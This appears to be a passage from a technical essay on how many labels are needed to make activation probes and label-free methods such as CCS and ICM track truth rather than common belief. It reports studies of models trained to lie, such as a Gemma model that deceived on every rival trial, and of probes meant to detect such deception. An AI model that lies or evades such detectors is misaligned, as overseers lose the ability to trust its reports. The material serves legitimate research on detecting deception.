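Truth probes are usually much less accurate than the classifiers in these theorems. If a direction is 80% accurate when read the right way round, a random statement lies on its proper side 80% of the time. One correct label therefore picks the right sign with a probability of 80%. With five labels, a researcher can choose the sign that fits the majority, which is right with probability

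10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ = 0.94

The table gives the same probability for other cases.

| Accuracy of the direction | 1 label | 3 labels | 5 labels | 11 labels | 21 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% | 83% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% | 97% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% | over 99% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

A wrong sign turns 80% accuracy into 20%. One label gives the right sign 80% of the time, so the expected accuracy after one label is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, which matches Castelli and Cover's formula for the error after one label. After five labels, the expected accuracy is about 77%.

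A researcher can see how far the probe scores each statement from its boundary, and needs fewer labels by choosing statements far from it than by choosing at random. In the two-normals model, an 80% accurate probe has class means of 0.84 and −0.84. A statement with a score of 2 is about 29 times as likely to come from the class with the positive mean as from the other. One label on such a statement correctly identifies which side is true about 97% of the time, more often than five random labels do. About one statement in eight scores at least this far from zero.

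These figures assume correct labels. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the probe's errors, the reliability of one random label falls from 80% to 74%, and that of five from 94% to 89%.

They also assume that the labelled statements resemble the ones the probe will classify. More labels on plain questions would have confirmed the original sign of Lampinen and colleagues' probe without revealing that the sign reversed on "opposite day".

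### Anchors that need no human label

Logic can supply the sign instead, as Burns and colleagues suggested. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" and "Cows lay eggs" in different groups. If exactly one of them is true, whichever one that is, then "Cats are mammals and cows lay eggs" must be false, so the group that contains this conjunction is the false one. Joining the two with "or" gives a true sentence, which identifies the true group. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023), in *Surely You’re Lying, Mr. Model*, used conjunctions in this way to make CCS fully unsupervised.

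A single conjunction is weak evidence, but a researcher can write as many as needed. Suppose a probe is 80% accurate on simple statements and 75% accurate on conjunctions, with independent errors and balanced classes. When it puts two statements in different groups, they have opposite truth values 68% of the time. In another 16% of cases both are false, so their conjunction is false 84% of the time. The probe then puts the conjunction in the false group 0.84 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.25 = 67% of the time. A majority vote over 101 such conjunctions would give the right sign more than 99% of the time.

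Some statements are false by their form alone, such as "Cats are mammals and cats are not mammals". Using them to identify the false side doesn't require the probe to have sorted simple statements correctly. But people rarely write such sentences, so a model may not represent them the same way as ordinary falsehoods.

Questions with several competing answers also break the symmetry. If exactly one of four answers is right, and the probe puts one answer at one end and three at the other, the end with one answer must be the true end. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on labels it generates itself, using the similar rule that two different answers cannot both be true. The prompts also contain the words "True" and "False", whose meanings the model has already learned.

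A model's own answers could also serve as an anchor. In the 2022 experiments, the models' answers were right 62.8% of the time on average, and CCS was right 71.2% of the time. If their errors were independent, the two would agree on about 55% of questions, which would be enough to choose the right sign about 98% of the time with 400 test questions. But this anchor would fail if a model systematically gave false answers, which is one of the cases these methods are meant to detect.

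Conjunctions avoid that problem, provided that the same end of the direction means "true" for simple and compound sentences. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements in Llama-3.1-8B also worked on conjunctions and disjunctions (sentences joined by "or"), and did notably better on conjunctions for three of the topics. Labels determined which end meant "true" when these probes were trained, so the result is some evidence that the same end means "true" for compound sentences.

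The CCS results are harder to interpret. In *CCS on compound sentences*, probes trained on simple answers with Llama 3 70B averaged 75% on conjunctions but only 61% on disjunctions, where random directions averaged 55%. Probes trained with labels on each type of sentence reached 97%, so the activations contained the answers. The write-up suggests that disjunctions were harder because "or" can include or exclude the case where both parts are true. The 75% on conjunctions is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the sign carried over if labels chose the sign again for each type of sentence.

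### Would an anchor expose the wrong feature?

Logical anchors can expose some features that could be mistaken for truth. For example, a probe might detect whether a statement mentions an animal. An animal statement joined to one about geography still mentions an animal, whether the joining word is "and" or "or". Joining a true statement to a false one gives a false conjunction but a true disjunction, so the conjunction implies that the animal group is false, while the disjunction implies that it is true. A researcher who checked both would notice the contradiction, but one who checked only conjunctions would conclude that statements about animals are false.

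A probe for people's beliefs could pass every check if those beliefs are consistent. A consistent person who accepts one statement and rejects another also rejects their conjunction and accepts their disjunction. The same person rejects statements that are false by their logical form and accepts at most one of several competing answers. Each of these anchors would therefore fix the sign of a direction for popular belief, with "accepted" in place of "true".

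Logic alone cannot determine which of a set of logically independent simple statements are true. There are 2ⁿ ways to assign true and false to n such statements, and each assignment gives consistent values to every sentence built from them with "and", "or" and "not". Conjunctions can reveal that a probe has swapped true and false across simple and compound sentences together, but they rule out none of the 2ⁿ assignments to the simple statements.

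## How many labels separate truth from its rivals, and which ones?

Logic cannot settle which simple statements are true, so a researcher has to label some of them. Suppose a label-free search has narrowed the possibilities to k candidate features, one of which is truth, and each feature assigns an answer to every statement. The number of labels needed to find truth depends on k, but much more on which statements the researcher labels.

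### Choosing from a list of candidates

A label is either "true" or "false", so m labels have at most 2ᵐ possible outcomes. Telling k candidates apart requires at least k outcomes, and therefore at least log₂ k labels. With 64 candidates, the minimum is six. Reaching it requires a statement that 32 candidates classify as true and 32 as false, then one that splits the remaining 32 evenly, and so on. If the signs are also unknown, each feature counts as two candidates, which adds one label to the minimum.

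Such statements may not exist. Suppose each of 63 rivals differs from truth on a single subject, and a different one for each rival, as the beliefs of 63 communities might if each community were wrong about a different subject. Each label then eliminates at most one rival, and the researcher may need 63 labels.

Random labels are easier to analyse. Suppose a candidate is wrong on more than a share ε of statements. It agrees with one random label with probability below 1 − ε, and with m of them with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). The probability that any of k such candidates survives is therefore below k · e^(−εm). To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

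m ≥ (ln k + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For k = 64 and ε = δ = 0.05, this gives 144 labels, compared with six well-chosen ones. The simplest theorem of Balcan and Blum has the same form but uses ln(2/δ), because it also allows for an unlucky unlabelled sample. That raises the number to 157.

The number of random labels needed grows slowly with the number of candidates. With ε at 5%, 64 candidates require 144 labels, and a million would require 337. The required accuracy matters far more, since reducing ε to 1% raises the number for 64 candidates to 716. Rivals unrelated to truth are easy to eliminate because each contradicts half of all random labels. If all 63 rivals were like this, 11 random labels would be enough.

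These calculations assume that the truth feature is never wrong. If it makes mistakes, the researcher has to compare candidates' error rates instead of discarding a candidate after one wrong answer. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 6,300 labels on randomly chosen statements are then enough for the same k, ε and δ. Comparing two candidates only on statements where they disagree takes far fewer labels. If the better one is right on 80% of those statements, five labels are enough to identify it 94% of the time.

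### Where truth and belief agree

Suppose the common belief differs from truth on 3% of statements. The calculation that gave 144 labels above was not meant to rule out this belief, because it tolerated errors of up to 5%. The probability that m random labels all miss the 3% is 0.97ᵐ, which first falls below 5% at m = 99. So a researcher needs 99 random labels for a 95% chance of labeling at least one statement where truth and the belief differ.

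That label must also be correct, and people supply most labels. When the common belief about a statement is wrong, they would tend to label the statement according to that belief. Such a label counts against truth and in favour of its rival. If people always labelled this way, a learner that discards every candidate that disagrees with a label would have a 95% chance of discarding truth after 99 labels, and more labels from the same people would raise that chance.

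Better labellers help if they are right more than half the time on the statements where truth and the belief differ. If experts are right on 70% of these statements and err independently, most of 15 labels will match the truth rather than the belief 95% of the time. The researcher would have to label about 500 random statements to find 15 of these.

*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) studied whether to fine-tune language models on many poor labels or fewer good ones. Quantity mattered most in some cases and quality in others, and sometimes a mixture gave higher accuracy at a lower cost than either alone. With many labels, errors that are independent of the rival tend to cancel out, but errors that follow a common belief do not, so quality should matter most here.

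Labelling only statements on which people are reliable, as easy-to-hard generalisation does, avoids wrong labels but cannot separate truth from what people believe, however many labels are used. The two agree on all of those statements, so the training set is the same whichever one the researcher has in mind, and the learner must return the same probe.

What the probe learns then depends on how the model represents the two features. Suppose truth adds t or −t to an activation along one direction, and belief adds b or −b along another. On the training statements the two always have the same sign, so the difference between the class averages points along the sum of both. On a true statement that people disbelieve, a probe using this direction gives a score proportional to

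t² − b²

A probe trained on labeled easy questions follows whichever the model represents more strongly, truth or belief. Training without labels decides between these two features in the same way.

Labelling only the 3% would not work either, because truth is always the opposite of belief there, so a probe for the reversed belief would fit perfectly. Two labels are enough if truth and belief agree on one labelled example and disagree on the other. The first label rules out reversed truth and reversed belief, and the second rules out belief.

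### Finding the statements that separate two candidates

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) turned this idea into a method, mainly for images, in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. In one task, the goal was to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, but every labelled waterbird appeared against water and every labelled landbird against land. A classifier for the background would have been right on every labelled photograph. They trained a network with two outputs, both of which had to fit the labels. They also penalised any statistical dependence between the outputs on unlabelled photographs, in which both kinds of bird appeared against both backgrounds. One output could then learn the bird and the other the background. They then labelled the photographs on which the outputs disagreed most and kept the more accurate output.

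With four of these labels, the method did better than two ways of fine-tuning an ordinary classifier with 128 labels. On a task that combined pictures of digits and vehicles, one label was enough to choose the better output.

This would be harder to apply to truth and common belief because the two are far from independent. If they agree on 97% of a balanced set of statements, they share about 0.81 bits of information out of a possible 1, so the penalty would push the two outputs away from matching truth and belief. The researcher would need unlabelled statements on which truth and belief often differ, and would have to find them without knowing which are true.

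### Probes trained where the model is truthful

The agreement argument shows that labels cannot distinguish between two features, but the model's representation might still favour truth. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. Their models, like those EleutherAI used for VINC-S, are truthful when the prompt mentions Alice and make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. For example, Bob accepts an addition result if its first digit is one too high, such as 23 + 45 = 78. The researchers fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets.

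The main test trained each probe on the easiest quarter of questions in Alice's contexts and evaluated it on the hardest quarter in Bob's. Mallen and colleagues measured the share of the performance gap that the probe recovered:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe trained to predict Bob's answers had an AUROC of 0.53 on average, which is the floor. A probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts had an AUROC of 0.87, which is the ceiling. The best method reached 0.79, about three-quarters of the way from floor to ceiling.

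| Method | Training data | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions, labelled | 75% |
| Logistic regression on single prompts | Alice's easy questions, labelled | 68% |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Principal component of differences | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Principal component of differences | All questions | 36% |
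| CCS | All questions | 15% |

The label-free methods did much worse when trained on all the data, which is how a researcher without labels would want to use them. Restricting the training data to Alice's easy questions raised CCS's score from 15% to 54%. Knowing which contexts are truthful is therefore a valuable form of supervision, even if the probe never sees the answers.

Mallen and colleagues point out that in Alice's contexts, the correct answer is also the answer the model will give, so a probe trained on labels from those contexts could learn either. Probes in the middle layers usually learned the correct answer, while those in later layers sometimes followed the model's output. The researchers therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe came close to its best score on the training distribution. That rule needs no labels from Bob's contexts, but they chose it partly because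 middle layers had generalised better in their own tests.

These results are encouraging, but truth is easier to separate from Bob's answers than from a common misconception. The model learned Bob's errors in fine-tuning and makes them only when his name is in the prompt, whereas a misconception learned from millions of documents doesn't depend on a cue like that.

### Perfect aliasing

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, the same ambiguity often has the opposite result. The study uses a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit correctly to an ally and the opposite to a rival. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial.

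On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. *The Truth Was Never Gone* calls this complete agreement between two labels perfect aliasing. On rival trials, the two are always opposite, so if a probe trained only on ally trials has an AUROC of *a* for truth on rival trials, its AUROC for the prescribed answer on those trials is 1 − *a*.

A version of Google's Gemma-2-9B trained by trial and error lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. At its final layer, probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. A researcher who saw only the first result might have concluded that the model had stopped representing the truth.

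Even high validation accuracy on ally trials doesn't show whether a probe follows truth or a rival. For one prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were both 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, but their AUROCs on rival trials were 0.080 and 0.986. In some other models, which gave every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, probes trained on ally trials also mostly followed truth, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

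The layer also mattered here. Among the models that the study plotted layer by layer, every ally-trained probe that reversed at the last layer had scored 1.000 at some earlier layer. Together with the results from the quirky models, this suggests that middle layers are a reasonable choice when a researcher has no separating labels. That choice still relies on an assumption about how models usually work, which the researcher cannot check with the training labels.

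The study does not show how few rival labels would be enough. Its mixed probes trained on about 700 examples, around half of them rival trials, while the ally probes trained on about 350 examples. If truth and the prescribed answer were the only candidates, one correct label on a rival trial would be enough to distinguish them. A real monitor may not have even one such label, because someone would first have to catch a deceptive answer.

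The prompt also states the bit outright, so the successful probes may have read a copy of it. When a Gemma model was told to deceive and had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, mixed probes again reached 1.000, but only in deeper layers. In a second run, the ally-trained probe fell to 0.374 at one of these layers.

### When the model itself is wrong

A label that separates truth from a rival can still mislead a researcher who wants to know what the model takes to be true. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) compared whether a model's answer was correct with whether the model judged it correct when asked afterwards. Lu tested four models with at most 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems and questions about film actors. The model gave one correct and one incorrect answer to each question, and Lu kept only questions on which the model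 was confident in both judgements.

Correct answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses help distinguish a direction for correctness from one for the model's judgement. A correctness direction should rank the rejected correct answers higher, and a judgement direction should rank the endorsed wrong answers higher. Lu took the difference between the average activations for correct and incorrect answers in one subject and tested it on the other. In all eight tests, this direction ranked the endorsed wrong answers higher, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874. The training data included both kinds of answer, all correctly labelled.

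Giving the conflicts more weight did not solve the problem. Lu calculated a second direction, weighting all four combinations of correctness and judgement equally so that neither predicted the other. On conflicts in the other subject, its AUROC for correctness was between 0.167 and 0.441, which is below chance. Even on new questions from the same subject, it was above chance in only one of eight cases.

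This apparent problem for separating labels has a simple explanation. When a model confidently gives a wrong answer, it may not represent a better one for a probe to find. A probe that follows what the model represents as true may then be doing what label-free methods aim for. Labels in such cases pull the probe away from this and towards facts that the model may not represent at all.

A label is therefore useful only if it is for a statement that people get wrong and the model gets right. If the model is right on only a third of the 3% of statements that people get wrong, these make up 1% of all statements, and a 95% chance of finding at least one requires labeling 299 randomly chosen statements.

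These statements are also hard to recognise. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* discards questions that the assistant gets wrong. If the assistant repeats a common mistake while representing the right answer internally, this rule would remove the most valuable cases.

### Rivals that a researcher can set against truth

Some rivals depend on the context instead of the claim, and a researcher can separate them from truth using facts that everybody knows. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* gives the example of asking for 7 + 6 in square brackets. "(13)" is correct but breaks the formatting instruction, while "[11]" follows it but is wrong, so a probe for compliance would rank the wrong answer higher.

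The study built similar tests for two other rivals. In one, worked examples that rewarded wrong answers made the false answer the more likely continuation. In the other, the prompt described a character who privately believed something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but did not tell the model to express that belief. Eight existing linear probes for truth and deception each failed at least one of the three tests.

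A new linear probe passed all three tests. It was trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflicted with instructions, all of which could be labeled without expert knowledge. These examples directly separated truth from compliance, but the probe also distinguished truth from likelihood and from the character's belief. The right labels can evidently rule out rivals that the researcher did not specifically target.

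The same approach cannot expose a common belief, because elementary facts are precisely those on which people agree with the truth.

### How little data can a probe learn from?

The calculations for a list of candidates assume that the features are already known, but training a probe from scratch also requires finding its direction. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested how well trained probes work when one class is extremely rare. They trained probes to detect spam, and to detect dishonest answers from Llama 3.3 70B, using as few as one example of the rare class.

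Adding many ordinary examples helped. With one to ten rare examples, using 1,750 ordinary emails instead of the same number as the rare examples raised the AUROC of the five best types of probe by 0.045 on average. For dishonesty, using 340 honest answers raised it by 0.055. With 50 to 150 rare examples, the advantage almost disappeared. Doubling the spam examples with synthetic ones from a language model helped about as much as doubling them with real ones, but adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, probably because they learned the synthetic style.

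Tyagi and Heimersheim did not test truth against a rival, so their few examples may separate dishonesty from honesty but not from everything that accompanies it in the dataset. Their results bear more on the practical question of whether a few unusual labels among hundreds of ordinary ones can influence a probe. A probe for common belief that fits 340 ordinary labels and misses three separating ones is still 99% accurate on its training data. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave the rare class extra weight for their linear probes. A researcher could do the same for separating labels, but would first have to identify them.

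A direction found with few labels can also be only modestly accurate. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) used fifty questions and their answers to find a direction that separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.693, substantially better than the probability the language model gave to each answer. In the two-normals model, this AUROC corresponds to an accuracy of about 64%. A probe this inaccurate could easily fail to separate truth from a belief that differs from it on 3% of statements.

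### Combining easy labels with label-free methods

If easy labels exclude some rivals and label-free constraints exclude others, using both might leave only truth. Canavan and colleagues tried this in two ways. They again used the number comparisons as labelled data and drew the unlabelled data from the harder task.

The simpler method trains one probe on a weighted sum of two losses, the CCS loss on the hard examples and an ordinary labelled loss on the easy ones. The method cannot rule out a belief that is right about numbers and consistent under negation, because neither loss penalises it. In the earlier example, the belief feature had a CCS loss of 0.0025 and the truth feature had 0.04. Adding a labelled loss that is equal for both still gives the belief feature the lower total, whatever the weights.

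Labels on number comparisons may not exclude political leaning, which is unrelated to which number is larger. A probe can add a leaning direction to one that works for numbers. The added direction makes almost no difference on number comparisons, so the labelled loss stays low, but it lowers the CCS loss on political statements. This may be why the method combining the two losses still followed leaning instead of accuracy on the LIAR statements.

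The other approach is an ensemble, which adds up the scores of many probes. Canavan and colleagues used 128 or 256 directions, either random or the leading principal components. In one version, each new probe counted positively if it agreed with the ensemble so far on most examples and negatively otherwise. In another, the weight of each probe was proportional to

e^((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1)

where the AUROC is its score on the easy labelled data. A perfect probe thus gets about 148 times the weight of one at chance. But if one of 128 probes is perfect and the rest are at chance, the perfect one still has only 54% of the total weight, and with 256 probes it has 37%. Directions along which activations vary a lot also contribute larger scores, so a salient feature can have more influence than its weight suggests. Scaling every probe's scores to the same variance made accuracy worse on the problems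 that included a professor's opinion.

The combined probes that succeeded on LIAR and failed on the news comments were ensembles of principal components. When the data mixed mathematics with political claims, an ensemble weighted using easy labels ranked the mathematical solutions poorly. Canavan and colleagues conclude that both approaches help only partially. They tested a common belief only indirectly, through the professor's opinion. Labels on number comparisons could not have separated a widespread misconception from truth in any case.

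### Where could separating labels come from?

A label that separates truth from common belief has to come from something other than people's current opinion, such as later events, proofs, measurements or past errors that people have since corrected.

**Facts settled later** give labels that nobody could have known when the model finished training. A researcher can record people's predictions and the probe's scores, then wait. But the model is usually uncertain too, so each outcome carries little information. Suppose a truth feature gives events a 70% chance, people give them 40%, and 70% is correct. If the outcomes are independent, it takes about 17 of them on average to favour the feature over people's predictions by 20 to 1. If the feature gives 60% and people give 50%, with 60% correct, it takes about 150. Events that the model can predict confidently and people cannot would be far more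 useful, but there may be few of them.

**Formal proof** can settle a statement with near certainty, even when experts expected the opposite. In 1966, a computer search found that

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

which refuted a conjecture that Euler had made almost two centuries earlier. Anyone can check the equation, and a label for the conjecture at that time would have separated truth from expert opinion. Proofs are mostly limited to mathematics and computer programs, though, and a direction that works there may not work elsewhere. When Lu moved the correctness direction from mathematics to questions about film actors, its AUROC on the conflicts was between 0.167 and 0.300. That is only suggestive, because the model's own judgement was wrong on all of those cases.

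**Measurements** cover more subjects, and a researcher can choose where to make them. In the diamond vault example, the owners could hide a scale under the diamond. If the footage looks normal but the scale shows that the diamond is gone, the reading separates the facts from what a person would conclude from the video. But the scale also adds a new rival to truth, because the system might represent what the scale will read. If a thief swapped the diamond for a fake of the same weight, both the footage and the reading would look normal, so the researcher would need a different kind of measurement to tell truth from the predicted reading.

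Measurements are hard to obtain, so it would help to know which cases to check. Mallen and colleagues recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions and flagged examples whose outputs looked unusual. Their detector, trained without any untruthful examples, distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.94. A similar detector could help find cases where the model's output differs from its internal representation, although it would be less likely to flag a misconception also present in the examples it treated as normal.

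**Corrected errors** are the easiest source of these labels, because the labels already exist. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* includes five characters with outdated views, among them a Ptolemaic astronomer, a phrenologist and a chemist who believes in phlogiston, with about 100 questions for each. These questions separate truth from what people used to believe. But people today know the right answers, and the model's training texts contain them, so a probe for current expert opinion would pass every question.

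To separate truth from the opinion of the time, a researcher could train a model only on text written before a common belief was corrected. The later discovery would supply labels that contradict almost all of the training text on that subject. These labels would help only where the model had already inferred the right answer from that text.

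## Why do label-free methods often reach high accuracy anyway?

On many standard tests, methods without labels are nearly as accurate as training on correct labels, even though the conditions examined so far give little reason to expect such methods to find truth. Internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025, has produced the most impressive results. It labels a whole dataset by searching for labels that a language model can predict from one another.

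### How the search works

ICM uses a pretrained model, meaning one that has only learned to predict text. Each claim in the dataset ends with the words "I think this Claim is", followed by "True" or "False". To score a set of labels, ICM hides one label at a time, shows the model all the other labelled claims, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. If D is the labelled set, with claims xᵢ and labels yᵢ, its mutual predictability is

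P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims)

The full score also penalises contradictions:

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

I(D) counts the pairs of contradictory labels, such as when two different answers to one arithmetic problem are both marked true. The weight α starts at 50, and Wen and colleagues sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 to speed up the search.

One of their examples has four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. Only four of the 16 possible labellings contain no contradictions. Suppose the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 when honesty and correct code are both marked as more harmless, 0.7 when both are reversed, and 0.3 when only one is reversed. P(D) is then −0.4, −1.4 and −4.8, respectively. Labels that follow a single concept score higher than labels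 that mix two, and the model's existing concept of harmlessness determines whether the original or reversed labels score highest.

Trying every labelling is impossible for a realistic dataset, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight, and remove any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim and give it the label that the model finds more likely in light of the current ones.
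3. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent way of labelling the two claims involved and choose the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount d, keep it with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on.
5. Return to step 2, sometimes picking a claim that already has a label.

A change that lowers U by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the start and about a 2% chance after 1,000 steps, so the search can undo early mistakes before it settles. Step 3 matters because U's penalty for contradictions is weak. With α at 50, a contradictory pair, counted once in each order, lowers U only as much as reducing the probability of a single label from 0.90 to 0.865.

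### What ICM achieved

Wen and colleagues tested ICM with Llama 3.1 models on TruthfulQA, checking solutions to school mathematics problems, and judging which of two replies is more helpful and harmless. They fine-tuned each model on its own ICM labels and compared it with the same model fine-tuned on external labels.

| Task | Prompt with no examples | CCS | ICM | Fine-tuning on outside labels |
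|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 63% | 91% | 92% |
| Mathematics solutions | 48% | 67% | 77% | 78% |
| Helpfulness | 50% | 53% | 68% | 66% |

The outside labels were correct for the first two tasks. For helpfulness, each label was one person's judgement, which is noisy, so ICM could beat them. The CCS figures are for the best layer and whichever sign gave higher accuracy.

ICM also did well at telling which of two blog posts a man wrote, which people find hard. People were right about 60% of the time and ICM about 80%, as good as training on correct labels.

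In a larger test reported in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues trained a reward model, which scores an assistant's replies, on 5,000 pairs of replies labelled by a pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet. They then used the reward model to train an assistant. According to the reward model of a stronger Claude, this assistant was as good on average as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. An earlier version based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku outperformed its human-supervised counterpart.

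On a standard benchmark, however, the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 human labels scored higher on average than the one trained with ICM. It reached 66% on two difficult parts of the benchmark where most of the other reward models were near chance.

Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which ICM should fail. They counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one, but asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. A model given enough correct examples might well have noticed the rule, but nothing in ICM's search leads towards a preference that the model has no reason to expect.

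### Predictions instead of a probe

ICM does not read activations, so it avoids several difficulties that probes have. The model can use all of its computation to judge a claim, and truth does not need to keep the same direction under negation or across topics. The sign is also much less of a problem, because the model has learned from ordinary text what "True" and "False" mean.

Farquhar and colleagues' theorems don't directly apply to ICM either, because they assume the probe can be any function. ICM scores labellings with one fixed model, and some labellings are far easier for that model to predict than others.

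However, ICM can find only what is reflected in the model's predictions. The experiments with Alice and Bob showed that a probe can sometimes recover the right answer from a model that is about to give a wrong one. ICM would probably return Bob's answers in Bob's contexts, since the model predicts those answers there. And if a pretrained model predicts the labels a typical person would write for a dataset, a labelling that follows popular belief will be highly predictable. High accuracy from ICM is therefore little evidence that truth meets any of the classical conditions in the activations.

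### Much simpler techniques do nearly as well

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the gap each part of ICM closes between a prompt with no examples and a prompt with many correctly labelled ones.

Examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of it. On the mathematics task, four such examples raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points to 61%, while correct labels reached about 68%. Half of the random labels were "True" and half were "False", assigned regardless of which solutions were right. The examples could therefore only give the model information about the type of question and the format of the reply.

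Adding two more steps closed 83% to 100% of the gap. One was bootstrapping, in which the model's predictions from one round become the labelled examples in the next. The other was removing contradictions before the next round. On the training examples, for instance, Shrivastava and colleagues marked a solution as false if its answer differed from that of the solution to the same problem in which the model was most confident. Fine-tuning on labels made this way closed 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap for fine-tuned models.

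They had trouble reproducing ICM itself. On the helpfulness data, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples, and a researcher without the true labels would not have known when to stop.

They also found that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA used the correct answers, because it required two answers to a question to get the same label whenever their true labels matched. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that does not host its national government, and the wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow. Under the rule, these three must get the same label, and since they cannot all be right, they must all be wrong. This makes the 91% accuracy on TruthfulQA hard to trust. The use of correct answers probably does not explain most of that accuracy, though, because Wen and colleagues found that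 ICM did only moderately worse on TruthfulQA without a consistency rule.

**Larger training sets** weakened the label-free results. The original experiments used 2,000 to 2,600 training examples. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000, accuracy from fine-tuning on correct labels rose by roughly 10 percentage points. Most of the label-free versions did not improve, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy within two passes through the data.

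Their explanation is that a small fine-tuning run mostly brings out abilities the model already has, while a large one also teaches it something new. Correct labels contain information that the model lacks, but its own labels do not. If 23% of labels were wrong at random, a large dataset would average the errors out. But when the model makes the same kind of mistake throughout, more data only trains it to repeat that mistake more consistently.

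ICM may hit the same limit, but nobody has reported testing it at this scale. Labeling n examples with ICM takes about n²/2 runs of the model, or about 33,000 runs for 256 examples and 450 million for 30,000.

### Where does the information come from?

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) attribute the high accuracy to pretraining. Pretraining text contains graded exercises, fact-checks and quizzes with answers, which act as labels. The search adds no new labels, but pretraining and search together amount to learning with some labels.

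Their version of the score, called coherence, predicts the labels one after another instead of predicting each from all the rest:

χ = Σₙ log₂ P(yₙ | xₙ, the labelled claims before it)

This small change limits how many labellings can score well. The probabilities of all possible labellings now add up to one, so at most 1/p labellings can have a probability of p or more. If the model gives each of 100 labels a probability of 0.9, the whole labelling has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰ and a coherence of −15.2. At most about 37,600 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings can score at least that well, whereas all 2¹⁰⁰ can have the same loss under CCS with an unrestricted probe.

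The count does not say whether truth is among the survivors. For that, Qiu and colleagues prove a bound on how far a labelling's accuracy on N randomly chosen labelled questions can differ from its accuracy on all of them:

√((−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. In the example, with N = 100 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.43, which guarantees very little. The paper also proves that the starting model with the best worst-case guarantee of this type is the one closest to the process that generated the data, but notes that this does not show its method beats others in practice.

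One objection is that the most coherent labelling might be a conspiracy theory. They reply that the pretrained model already assigns such labellings low probability because they conflict with its training text. This is a good answer for fringe beliefs but a weak one for a mistake that most of the training text repeats. They leave open whether coherence can single out the right set of beliefs.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, reach a compatible conclusion from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs. One popular label-free reward goes to whichever answer the model gives most often. If that answer has probability p, and training continues until it has fully adapted to the reward, the new probability is

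p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%, whether or not it is right.

In their experiments on a small Qwen model, training with this reward at first did as well as training on correct answers. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings. When He and colleagues trained the model on 25 mathematics problems one at a time, with a reward for confidence, only three answers switched between right and wrong. For the other 22, training just made the model more confident in the answer it initially favored.

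The early gains can still be large. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports improvements of up to 12 percentage points on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions from using agreement among a model's own answers in place of labels.

### Does a classical condition explain the success?

Independent views do not explain the high accuracy of label-free methods, because answers sampled from one model share its misconceptions. The results of He and colleagues show what happens when the most common answer is wrong.

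Consistency under negation only partly explains the high accuracy. Removing this rule from ICM lowered accuracy moderately on TruthfulQA. On the helpfulness task, removing it led the search to give every claim the same label nearly every time, since identical labels are trivially easy to predict. The rule therefore mainly keeps both labels in use on that task.

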